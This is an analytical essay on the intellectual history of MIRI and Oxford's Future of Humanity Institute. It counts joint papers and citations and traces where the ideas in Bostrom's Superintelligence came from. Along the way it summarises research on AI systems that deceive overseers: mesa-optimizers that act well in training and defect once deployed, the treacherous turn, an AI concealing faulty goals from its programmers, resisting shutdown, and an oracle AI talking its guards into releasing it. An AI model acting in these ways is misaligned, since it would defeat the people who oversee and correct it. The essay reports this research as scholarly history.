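Hubinger and colleagues studied what can go wrong when training produces a system with a goal of its own. Engineers shape a neural network's behaviour through training, which repeatedly adjusts the network so that it scores well on some objective. The resulting network may follow rules that work well, or it may itself search for actions that achieve a goal. Hubinger and colleagues called the second kind of network a "mesa-optimizer" and observed that its goal may differ from the one used in training.

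Suppose engineers train an agent to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors will score the same as one whose goal is to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent will skilfully pursue the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues called the task of matching the agent's goal to the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" means choosing a training objective that matches what people want.

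They worried most about a network that understands the training objective but has a different goal. Such a network might behave well during training so that nobody changes its goal, then stop doing so once it is in use. It would be hard to prevent the network from telling training and use apart. For instance, it might wait until it saw the factors of a famous large number that nobody could factorise at the time of training. They admitted that their work was speculative and that nobody knew how likely such networks were.

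*Risks from Learned Optimization* also extends the two institutes' earlier work. Even if someone solved the problem in *Corrigibility* by writing down a goal that makes an AI accept correction, a network trained on that goal might end up with a different one. FHI's Eric Drexler had proposed building advanced AI as a collection of narrow services instead of a single agent, and Hubinger and colleagues replied that any of those services could turn out to be a mesa-optimizer. Of the paper's 35 references, four have FHI authors and five have MIRI authors, counting *Corrigibility* for both.

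The paper prints no affiliations, so it is unclear whether the two institutes produced it jointly. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows two of its authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, at a discussion of AI safety in an FHI meeting room in January 2018, but that does not mean they worked at FHI.

### Subjects without joint work

The table gives rough counts by title from the lists of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, leaving out obvious repeats. Another reader might sort a few titles differently. The table also includes forecasting and decision theory for comparison.

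| Subject | MIRI's list | FHI's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, self-reference and tiling agents | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Biosecurity | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| AI governance | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Human enhancement | 1 | At least 20 | 1 |
| Population ethics | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Forecasting AI | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Decision theory | 6 | 5 | 1 |

More than a quarter of MIRI's articles belong to the first row. *Logical Induction* addressed logical uncertainty, or doubt about unproved mathematical statements. Work on self-reference and tiling agents concerns how a machine could safely build a successor at least as capable as itself.

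One plan is for the machine to act only when it can prove the action is safe, and to build successors that follow the same rule. It would then need to know that whatever its successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of mathematics can't prove, in general, that its own proofs are reliable. The machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor must then build one with a still weaker system. MIRI's researchers looked for ways to avoid this weakening.

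*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* is the only one of these 32 papers that FHI also lists, and its FHI connection is uncertain. If the ten joint papers were spread randomly across MIRI's 118 articles, the chance that none was among the 32 would be only about 4%, so the lack of joint work in logic is probably not due to chance.

The subjects FHI pursued alone have little to do with logic. Its biosecurity researchers studied how dangerous knowledge spreads, which groups might misuse biotechnology, and which measures slowed the spread of COVID-19. Its philosophers asked how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Its governance team proposed, among other things, that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits. MIRI published its seven governance papers only after that team had left Oxford.

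### Does citation cross where co-authorship does not?

The footnotes to Sandberg's history partly show which subjects FHI shared with MIRI and which it pursued alone. His sections on biological risk, AI governance, human enhancement and ethics have 34 notes. Three of them cite work with a MIRI author, all joint FHI–MIRI papers: *Racing to the Precipice*, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and *Embryo Selection*.

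That is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because Sandberg's section on AI risk and alignment has almost the same pattern. Only one of its 13 notes, the one for *Corrigibility*, lists a MIRI author, yet Armstrong's citations and acknowledgements show that FHI's alignment researchers read MIRI's work. Sandberg was recording what FHI produced, so his notes would rarely mention MIRI even if FHI had borrowed heavily from it. The reference lists of the original papers are a better test.

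In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the "quantilizer", an AI that chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take. This makes it less likely to do something extreme than an AI that picks the best action it can find. FHI lists a 2019 workshop paper by Ryan Carey called *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, where "specification-gaming" means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. An idea from a MIRI paper with no Oxford author became the subject of an FHI paper with no MIRI author, though Carey had worked at MIRI and may have brought the idea with him.

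The titles and author names on MIRI's logic papers don't show what their authors read. A count of references would have to separate Oxford work cited as motivation from Oxford work used in the mathematics. A logician at MIRI might cite Bostrom in the introduction to explain why safe machines matter, then rely entirely on other logicians for the mathematics. That citation would show that the institutes shared a motive, but only Oxford work used in the mathematics would show that they shared a method.

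### Could one community have divided the work?

FHI and MIRI may have divided the work, with MIRI taking the mathematics of reasoning machines and FHI taking pandemics and public policy. Specialists can share aims without writing papers together, so a lack of joint papers on a subject doesn't prove that the two institutes were separate.

MIRI's specialists in logic worked with Oxford on some problems and not on others, as specialists in one community would. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky all wrote papers on logic without Oxford co-authors, and all three wrote *Corrigibility* with Armstrong at Oxford.

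Co-authorship within FHI suggests that specialisation alone did not keep its biosecurity researchers from writing with MIRI, because they did write with FHI colleagues who worked on AI. Of the five papers in Sandberg's notes on biological risk, at least four have an author who also wrote about AI at FHI. Allan Dafoe, who led the governance team, co-wrote one on tracing engineered organisms to the laboratory that made them. Sören Mindermann, who had worked with Armstrong on inferring people's preferences, co-wrote another on COVID-19. These researchers moved easily between subjects when the specialists were in the same institute, but nobody from MIRI joined them.

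Sharing a building may explain FHI's joint work on subjects such as pandemics better than sharing a way of thinking does. Sandberg recalls that he often failed to reach his office because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. MIRI's researchers were 5,000 miles away and had no such chance to join a paper on pandemics. The comparison therefore shows that a researcher's institute affected whom they wrote with, but not that the two staffs held different assumptions.

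Forecasting and decision theory allow a fairer comparison because both institutes worked on them in the same years. Four of MIRI's seven forecasting papers are also on FHI's list, but only one of MIRI's six decision theory papers is. Decision theory had two separate projects, Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's, and the only joint paper was part of Yudkowsky's. This suggests that the institutes did not simply divide the work between them, which would probably have left few separate projects on a subject both had chosen.

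Reference lists could help show whether the two institutes formed a single community of specialists or two separate communities. Papers on logic and papers on pandemics would use different technical sources either way, but only in a single community would they cite the same few works to explain why the research matters. The best papers to check are those with no author who had ties to both institutes, since Armstrong, Shulman or Carey would be likely to cite work from both wherever they worked.

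## How much of Bostrom's Superintelligence comes from MIRI-era writing?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book to come out of FHI, and some readers regard it as an academic version of what Yudkowsky had been writing at MIRI for years. That view combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Bostrom cites MIRI's researchers. Anyone can check this in his bibliography.
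- Yudkowsky stated the book's main ideas before Bostrom did. To check this, one has to find the earliest dated text for each idea.
- Bostrom took the ideas from Yudkowsky. Dates alone can't show this, because two people can reach an idea separately or take it from the same third person. It needs evidence of contact, such as a shared draft or a credit in a note.

### What Bostrom cites

Of the about 470 entries in the bibliography, 22 have an author who was probably working at MIRI when the work appeared. Yudkowsky wrote nine alone and one with Bostrom, and Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote six. Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon, Peter de Blanc, Kaj Sotala and Daniel Dewey account for the rest. Only Bostrom, Sandberg and Robin Hanson have more entries than Yudkowsky.

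About 148 of the entries concern AI, counting work on whole brain emulation. These include all 22 MIRI entries except Shulman and Bostrom's paper on embryo selection, so MIRI's share of the AI references is 21/148, or about 14%. Three of the 21 are joint papers.

Dewey may not have worked at MIRI in 2011, and Shulman may have left its staff by 2012. Without the three AI papers affected by these doubts, the share falls to 12%. A stricter rule about what concerns AI could raise it. If the rule kept only 120 entries but all 21 by MIRI authors, the share would be 17.5%.

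As a baseline, about 12 of the AI-related entries (8%) have an author who was then at FHI, counted by the same rule. Bostrom cited MIRI's researchers on AI more often than he cited himself and his FHI colleagues. FHI had made AI a main subject only around 2011, so there was less Oxford work to cite, and the difference does not mean that he favoured MIRI.

A citation database could easily miss 12 of the 22 entries. MIRI published eight of those 12 itself, and the other four are a web page, a forum post, a working paper and a conference talk.

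Only six of the 22 appeared before 2009, when Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky wrote all six. The other 16 came out while Bostrom was writing, so he could have influenced them as well as learned from them.

Bostrom names Yudkowsky in the main text of five of the fifteen chapters and Shulman in one more:

| Chapter | MIRI author | Subject on those pages |
|---|---|---|
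| 4. The kinetics of an intelligence explosion | Yudkowsky | How far apart human and machine intelligence could be |
| 6. Cognitive superpowers | Yudkowsky | An AI that escapes its computer by ordering DNA through the post |
| 7. The superintelligent will | Yudkowsky | The mistake of expecting alien minds to have human motives |
| 11. Multipolar scenarios | Shulman | Groups of copied minds that act as one organism |
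| 12. Acquiring values | Yudkowsky | An AI that wants to be friendly |
| 13. Choosing the criteria for choosing | Yudkowsky | What humanity would want if it were wiser |

The book's longest discussion of Yudkowsky's work is in chapter 13 and runs to about six pages. The endnotes cite MIRI's work in more parts of the book. Bostrom's notes to chapter 14, on strategy, for example, cite Shulman's report on why advanced AI systems might cause a catastrophe. The book's index is unreliable for finding these citations, since it omits at least four pages of notes that cite Yudkowsky.

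### Whom Bostrom thanks

Bostrom thanks 60 people for long discussions that helped clarify his thinking. Four of them, Benya Fallenstein, Salamon, Shulman and Yudkowsky, worked at MIRI then or had worked there before. Katja Grace, who was writing reports for MIRI around that time, may count as a fifth. The list also includes philosophers such as Derek Parfit and Daniel Dennett, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, and at least eight people who worked at FHI.

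The shorter lists are better evidence of who shaped the text. Eleven people gave especially detailed comments, including Shulman and Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time. Yudkowsky isn't among the eleven, and nobody from MIRI is among the six people Bostrom thanks for advice or research help on particular parts. Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer, who both worked for MIRI, helped prepare the manuscript.

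MIRI's staff read the book closely and helped to produce it, but so did many others. Bostrom warns that "the influences are too many to fully document". He adds that influence went both ways while he was writing, as some of his own ideas entered a wider conversation before he published them.

### Goertzel's argument

The strongest published case for Yudkowsky's priority comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build human-level machines and knew both men. In a review article that shares the main title *Superintelligence* with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) compared Bostrom's arguments with Yudkowsky's essays and found that "nearly all the core ideas" had appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking earlier or at the same time.

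Goertzel compared Bostrom to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 published a careful argument that machines might soon far surpass people. Informed readers already knew the argument from Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, but Chalmers made it precise enough for philosophers to examine. Goertzel thought Bostrom did the same for Yudkowsky, and called the book, "with only mild oversimplification", a union of Bostrom's skill in analysis and communication with Yudkowsky's creative ideas.

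Goertzel immediately added that this description wasn't quite fair to Bostrom, because Bostrom had contributed many detailed ideas of his own. But he still maintained that Yudkowsky had expressed every one of the big ideas first. That is a stronger claim than the one in Goertzel's abstract, where he wrote "nearly all" and allowed for ideas that appeared at the same time.

Goertzel reduced the position he attributed to both institutes to six steps:

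1. Superintelligence is very likely possible.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a likely route to it.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine will do.
4. A machine that starts with friendly goals and can rewrite itself will probably end up with different ones.
5. Its goals will probably have little in common with human values.
6. Quite likely, the human race will come to an end.

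Goertzel accepted the first four steps, partly accepted the fifth and doubted the sixth. The fourth step fits Bostrom's book badly. Bostrom argues that an advanced agent would usually try to keep its goals, because a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. In his account, the main danger is that the designers give the machine a bad goal to begin with. The list is also so general that its first three steps describe Vinge as well as Yudkowsky.

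Goertzel's evidence is uneven. He drew on years of reading mailing lists and talking to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but for most ideas he named no dated text by Yudkowsky. His main point of comparison was *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which came out in 2015 but collects older blog posts. He also criticised both institutes for the same reasons, which may have led him to stress what they shared.

### Eight ideas and their origins

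Tracing the book's ideas one at a time is a better test. Besides Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge, the people who matter most are Omohundro and the mathematician I. J. Good. The third column of the table lists works from Bostrom's bibliography that are relevant to each idea.

| Idea | Earliest clear statement known | Related works in the bibliography | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Good 1965; Yudkowsky 2008 and 2013 | Neither institute |
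| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2007–2008 | Omohundro 2007 and 2008; Bostrom 2012 | Omohundro |
| Orthogonality | Bostrom, 2012, under that name | Bostrom 2012; Armstrong 2013 | Older philosophy, restated at FHI |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yudkowsky 2004 | MIRI |
| Paperclip example | Bostrom, 2003, in a published paper | Bostrom 2003 | Uncertain |
| Singleton | Bostrom, by 2006, under that name | Bostrom 2006 | Bostrom, with older parallels |
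| Treacherous turn | Bostrom, 2014, under that name | Yudkowsky 2008 | Bostrom, with a partial precedent at MIRI |
| Oracle AI | Vinge, 1993, for a confined adviser | Vinge 1993; Yudkowsky 2002 | Neither institute |

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could start an intelligence explosion. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Bostrom quotes this passage in his first chapter and says that Good "might have been the first" to describe the essentials.

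Yudkowsky's version, in a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes, was about speed. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines as capable as people take over that research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

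Bostrom replaced this picture with a general formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate. If the system does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite within a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's essay.

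The formula is a good example of the detail that Goertzel credited to Bostrom. It contains the 1996 scenario as a special case and shows which assumption produces it. But Yudkowsky was already using the term "optimization power" in his 2008 blog posts, and Bostrom's bibliography includes one post from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson that year.

**Instrumental convergence** is the idea that agents with very different final goals may want the same means. Whether an AI wants to cure diseases or count grains of sand, it can usually do more if it stays in existence, keeps its goals, becomes smarter and gains resources. Goertzel called Bostrom's arguments for this "essentially the same ones" that Omohundro had given in 2008. That conflicts with Goertzel's claim about Yudkowsky only if he meant that Yudkowsky was the source.

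Omohundro did not work at MIRI, so his papers do not count towards the reference share. But the earliest of the three Bostrom cites was a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference. MIRI therefore helped spread an idea that nobody on its staff had written down in that form.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about something trivial. It resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century view that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want but not what to want, and Bostrom's bibliography includes two modern papers on that view. At FHI, Armstrong wrote a separate defence of the thesis in 2013. Yudkowsky at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he had reached a position similar to Bostrom's by the time he wrote for *Global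 Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He therefore can't have been the source of any version of the idea from before he changed his mind.

Coherent extrapolated volition is the clearest example of an idea Bostrom took from MIRI. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Bostrom credits the proposal to him.

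Bostrom also points out earlier ideas similar to Yudkowsky's, such as the philosopher David Lewis's suggestion that something is valuable to a person if that person would want to want it when perfectly rational and fully acquainted with it. Bostrom then goes beyond Yudkowsky by considering an AI that does whatever is morally right. A weaker version uses Yudkowsky's idea as one part of a new proposal, in which the AI would rule out morally wrong actions and choose among the rest by asking what humanity's extrapolated wishes favour.

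In the paperclip example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. Bostrom published the example in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Yudkowsky appears to have used paperclips in the same way on a mailing list that year. Both men wrote for the same small group of readers, so either could have picked up the example from the other.

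A **singleton** is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or a dominant AI. Bostrom coined the term and devoted a 2006 paper to the concept. At least one writer had published a similar prediction by 1970, arguing that handing government to machines would end in a single world dictatorship. In a note, Bostrom mentions a narrower idea of Yudkowsky's from 2001, the "Sysop", an AI that acts like an operating system for civilisation and regulates what people can do to one another.

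Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contains part of Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn. In its example, an AI trained to make people smile might please them while it is weak, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it is powerful. Yudkowsky called such failures especially dangerous because the system works until its circumstances change. Bostrom adds deliberate concealment. His AI understands that people would stop it, so it cooperates until they no longer can, which makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of safety.

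The two authors also chose similar examples elsewhere. One of Bostrom's examples of a badly stated goal is "Make us smile", which an AI could achieve by paralysing people's faces into permanent grins.

**Oracle AI.** An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may still be unsafe. In 1993 Vinge argued that people could not confine such a machine for long, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it could give them "helpful advice" that would set it free. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing a confined AI in typed conversations, and he persuaded the people guarding it to let him out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on oracles in 2012, and the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence* compares oracles with machines that carry out single commands, machines that act freely and machines that work as mere tools.

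Yudkowsky was clearly first with only one of these eight ideas, coherent extrapolated volition. He has some claim to two more, the paperclip example and the treacherous turn. Goertzel's "every one" is therefore wrong as a statement about origins.

Yudkowsky had discussed most of the main ideas in *Superintelligence* before 2014. By 2008 he had written about self-improving machines, confined AI and an AI that governs the world. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he also argued that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because it might have another use for their atoms. That argument combines indifferent goals with the pursuit of resources, so it contains the core of both orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

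The eight ideas mostly concern the part of the book Goertzel was reviewing, which is about machines with dangerous goals. Other parts have less to do with Yudkowsky. The second chapter draws on FHI's own work on brain emulation and human enhancement, and the eleventh on Hanson and Shulman. Near the end, Bostrom suggests the profit-sharing promise that FHI's governance team later developed. He calls it a "windfall clause" and imagines it applying to profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year.

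Bostrom also offers a strange plan for designers who can't work out which values to give an AI. They could tell it to do what it estimates superintelligent machines elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. He calls this the "Hail Mary", after a desperate long pass in American football. He notes that the plan would fail if every civilisation relied on it, because at least one has to solve the problem without it.

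### What a count of citations gets wrong

A citation count can understate how much Bostrom drew on other people's work. In his preface he warns of an "unfriendly superintelligence" without citing anyone, although readers of Yudkowsky would recognise the phrase as the opposite of his "Friendly AI". Bostrom also often uses "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a simple program that improves itself into a much more capable one.

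Contributions made in conversation are even harder to trace. In the notes to his last two chapters, Bostrom thanks Shulman for a term, for help with a mathematical model, and for a point about whether AI projects would abandon years of work if they learned it was unsafe. He cites no publication for any of the three, so a count of references to Shulman's papers would miss them.

Bostrom gives the model from *Racing to the Precipice* its own box in chapter 14 but leaves that joint paper out of the bibliography. The bibliography also omits the 2012 paper on oracle AI, although Bostrom's *CV* lists him as one of its three authors. If he left out his own papers on subjects he covered for several pages, the lack of a citation to someone else's work is weak evidence that he did not use it.

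Citations can also exaggerate how much the book depends on MIRI. In one note, Bostrom cites five works on decision theory, including Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, as examples of a debate, but he doesn't build on any of them. In another, he quotes a MIRI report by Shulman for a story about military cadets who thought that the American government would not restrain AI research even if the research risked catastrophe. Shulman had taken the story from Chalmers, a philosopher with no post at either institute, but the citation still counts toward MIRI's total.

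In the notes to the last three chapters, Bostrom cites no work by a MIRI author mainly to reject it, though he does cite other authors to disagree with them. For instance, he cites a physicist's defence of a principle about reasoning from one's own existence, then a reply that he co-wrote.

The notes have to be read individually, because matching them to the bibliography by computer would introduce errors. One note cites page 190 of a 2009 Bostrom article for a principle about technological progress, but that article runs from page 443 to page 445. The page number fits another of his 2009 publications, so the letters that distinguish them had evidently shifted. The same error affects his 2011 papers. These mistakes concern Bostrom's own work, so they do not change MIRI's share.

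### Did Bostrom take the ideas from Yudkowsky?

Bostrom was interested in superintelligence before MIRI existed. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a chronological list of writings, dates his essay *Predictions from Philosophy?* to 1997, four years before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Sandberg cites the same essay as evidence that FHI's members had long discussed the risk from AI. Yudkowsky's essay on accelerating machines is a year older than Bostrom's, but in it he looked forward to the Singularity, which he estimated would come in 2021 and said he would like to bring about sooner.

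Bostrom followed his essay with papers that cover much of the same ground as the book. In 1998 he estimated how soon computers might match the human brain. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he described how a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem people had given it. He used the paperclip example the next year and published his paper on singletons in 2006.

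These papers show that Bostrom knew about the danger before he began writing *Superintelligence*, so he did not learn about it from MIRI while writing the book. They do not show that he worked alone, because he and Yudkowsky had been in contact from early on. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness and referred to Yudkowsky's work on the subject.

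Bostrom also edited Yudkowsky's fullest early statement of the argument, his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In *Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) shared drafts of that chapter and his other one, on errors of judgment, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. He also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on the same subject as the book. Bostrom began his own chapter on AI in 2009, so he must have known Yudkowsky's argument well by then.

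The direction of influence is harder to trace after Bostrom began writing the book. A study group at FHI discussed it as he wrote, and its members turned some of the discussions into their own papers. In January 2011 FHI gave an early manuscript to attendees of its first conference on AI. Eleven of the 22 MIRI entries in the book's bibliography date from that year or later. If one of them shares an idea with the book, Bostrom may have found it there, or its author may have found it in his manuscript. Bostrom also wrote papers with MIRI researchers in those years, and the arguments in them can't be credited to either side alone.

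Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with a few of the book's ideas, including coherent extrapolated volition and the story of the AI that orders DNA. Another is probably the comparison between a village idiot and Einstein, which Goertzel had also met in Yudkowsky's book and talks. Bostrom, who names Yudkowsky on the page where he draws his own scale of intelligence, argues that the two, whom people tend to place at opposite ends, are very close together once the scale includes mice and possible machines. An AI that reached the village idiot's level might soon pass Einstein's.

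For most of the other ideas, Bostrom may have borrowed from MIRI-era writing, but nobody has shown that he did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had read Good and Vinge, belonged to the same online circles and heard many of the same objections. Each would probably have written about dangerous superintelligence without the other, though Bostrom's chapters on an AI's values would have been different without Yudkowsky.

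The January 2011 manuscript could help identify which ideas Bostrom took from MIRI. If an idea is missing from the manuscript but appears in both a MIRI paper from 2011 or 2012 and the finished book, Bostrom may well have borrowed it. MIRI is more likely to have borrowed an idea from Bostrom if it was already in the manuscript, unless Yudkowsky had stated it earlier.

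## How do other Oxford books and MIRI's own writings cite each other?

MIRI's researchers cited FHI's work regularly but sparingly. FHI authors wrote about 8% of the AI-related works cited in MIRI's 2014 research agenda and about 7% of those cited in its 2016 agenda. Oxford authors varied more in how much they used MIRI's work. Bostrom and his co-editor had Yudkowsky write the AI chapter of a 2008 book, but the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill seems to have drawn little on MIRI in 2022.

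### The counts

After *Superintelligence*, three Oxford books dealt partly with AI. Toby Ord of FHI wrote *The Precipice* (2020), about threats to humanity's survival. MacAskill, who worked mainly at another Oxford institute, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should do far more for future generations. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked what people would live for if technology solved their practical problems.

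The main MIRI works here are a bibliography compiled by Luke Muehlhauser in 2012, two research agendas, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has extra notes online. The count below uses the 82-entry *AI risk bibliography (draft)*. The finished version has 89 entries, so its share may differ a little.

The table applies the same counting rule in both directions. For the Oxford books, "own institute" means FHI.

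| From | Work | AI-related references | By the other institute | Reference share | By own institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Not counted | – | – | – |
| Oxford | *The Precipice* (2020), section on AI | Not counted | – | – | – |
| Oxford | *What We Owe the Future* (2022), entries A to Caplan and UK to Z | About 20 | 1 | 5% | 3 |
| Oxford | *Deep Utopia* (2024) | Not counted | – | – | – |
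| MIRI | AI risk bibliography, draft (2012) | 82 | 3 | 4% | About 20 |
| MIRI | Agent Foundations agenda (2014) | About 36 | 3 | 8% | At least 16 |
| MIRI | Machine learning agenda (2016) | About 105 | 7 | 7% | 6 |
| MIRI | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Not counted | – | – | – |

The figures for the draft bibliography and the 2016 agenda each include one joint paper. The 2016 figure also includes an open letter on research priorities, because Daniel Dewey co-wrote it after FHI hired him. Two 2015 papers by Owain Evans would raise that share to 9% if he had already joined FHI.

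FHI's share of the draft bibliography is low partly because the institute was young. Four of Bostrom's seven entries date from before 2005, when he founded it, and counting them would raise the share to 9%. Bostrom has as many entries as Ben Goertzel and two more than Yudkowsky.

Unlike the reference list of a research paper, Muehlhauser's bibliography was meant to include every source with an extended analysis of AI risk, whether or not he had used it. He also asked forum readers to tell him what he had missed, so the list is a rough guide to how much each group had written by 2012. MIRI's researchers wrote about a quarter of the entries, though he probably knew their work best. They wrote only about 14% of the AI references in *Superintelligence*, but Bostrom also cited a good deal of general AI research that Muehlhauser would have left out.

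### MIRI's use of *Superintelligence*

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein cite three FHI works: *Superintelligence*, the 2012 paper on oracle AI and Armstrong's paper on agents that learn values. Their reference list omits *Corrigibility*, although MIRI had issued it as a technical report shortly before the agenda. Including it would raise FHI's share of the references to 4 of 37, or 11%.

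The counting rule understates how much they used Bostrom's book, which counts once although they cite it at least eight times. They take their definition of "superintelligent" from it and use six of its chapters for particular claims:

| Chapter | What Soares and Fallenstein cite it for |
|---|---|
| 4 | An intelligence explosion is especially likely if an AI can acquire hardware, design it or improve its own software |
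| 6 | Total control of a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power |
| 8 | Most goals would give an AI reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes |
| 12 | People need a way to build systems that learn what to value |
| 13 | An AI could work out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think |
| 14 | Few researchers work on alignment compared with those making AI more capable |

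The entry for chapter 13 is odd because the idea is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, but they cite Bostrom for the idea and not Yudkowsky's 2004 paper. Someone who looked only at their citations would conclude that MIRI borrowed the idea from Oxford.

Chapter 8 matters more to the question of how independent the two institutes are. Both say that a very capable AI would come into conflict with people under most goals. Soares and Fallenstein argue for this in a single paragraph, relying on Omohundro for the claim that more resources help with nearly any goal and on Bostrom for the AI's incentive to deceive. Their agenda therefore adds little evidence for this conclusion beyond what Omohundro and Bostrom had already supplied.

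MIRI later worked on this argument itself. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues describe a learning system that knows its programmers want to repair its goals and hides the faults in them. They cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the scenario, then a 2016 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares that illustrates it formally. A formal model can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real AI systems will fit those assumptions.

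### MIRI's use of Oxford methods

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein cite Bostrom mostly to explain why their problems matter. None of their three FHI references is a work of logic, probability or decision theory, so the agenda's mathematics in those areas came from elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues took more of their technical ideas from FHI.

One of their eight research topics is how to stop an AI from causing large side effects. The main proposal they examine comes from a 2015 draft by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who were both probably at FHI. In this proposal, the AI's designers choose a few features that describe the state of the world. The AI predicts those features twice, once for its plan and once for a "null policy", such as doing nothing. The difference between the two predictions is the plan's impact, and the AI loses points for it.

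One way to measure the difference is the earth mover's distance. If we picture each prediction as a pile of probability, the distance depends on how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other.

Suppose an AI has to build a house for a poor family, and the only feature used to measure its impact is the family's yearly income in thousands of pounds. (The numbers are invented.) If the AI does nothing, their income stays at 20. If it builds the house and lets them move in, there is an 80% chance that their income rises to 25, which gives an impact of 0.8 × 5 = 4. If it builds the house and locks them out, their income stays at 20 and the impact is 0. Building the house fulfills the AI's instructions either way, so it locks the family out to keep its impact lower.

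Taylor and colleagues raise this objection too, with the same example of a house. They suggest separating effects by their causes. Changes caused by the AI achieving its goal, such as the family having somewhere to live, are probably intended, while other changes probably aren't. They admit this distinction is imperfect. The later collapse of a badly designed house would also be a result of building it, and buying materials is harmless even though it isn't a result of the finished house.

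Another of their topics began with a suggestion in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom considered an AI that stops once its plan is good enough instead of looking for the best possible plan. He acknowledged that the first good-enough plan it thinks of might still be extreme. For example, if someone asks it for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, its first plan might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily passes the test.

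Taylor's alternative was the quantilizer. She and her colleagues thought its main difficulty was finding a set of ordinary actions that is safe to choose from at random but still likely to include one that works. Ryan Carey then studied quantilizers in his 2019 FHI paper. Work on the problem had moved from Oxford to MIRI and back, with each institute criticising or developing the other's work.

On shutdown, Taylor and colleagues cite Armstrong's 2010 report, his paper with Orseau, and *Corrigibility*, and say that all three "leave much to be desired". They want an AI that neither causes nor prevents a change to its goals, protects its ability to be changed, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect that change.

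Armstrong wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten FHI entries in the two agendas. Without his works, FHI's share would fall to about 3% in 2014 and 2% in 2016. Taylor and colleagues also thank him twice, once for discussing shutdown and related problems.

By number of references alone, MIRI gave FHI no special attention, since some individuals at neither institute have as many entries in the reference lists as all of FHI. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, has three in the 2014 agenda. Paul Christiano has seven in the 2016 agenda, six of them blog posts, and Taylor and colleagues credit him with many of the initial ideas.

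The 2016 agenda also shows why the comparison with an author's own institute can mislead. Taylor and colleagues cite only seven works by FHI authors and six by MIRI authors, because the agenda is about machine learning and most of its references come from mainstream researchers in that field. The similar counts could be mistaken for the pattern expected of one cluster. In the 2014 agenda, which is about MIRI's own mathematics, works by MIRI authors outnumber works by FHI authors by at least 16 to 3.

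### What Oxford authors took from MIRI

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute's first large book on catastrophes, relied on MIRI for its account of the danger from AI, a dependence that does not show up in a count of references. According to FHI's page for the book, twenty-six experts contributed, on subjects from nuclear war to "general artificial intelligence". Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, including the one on AI.

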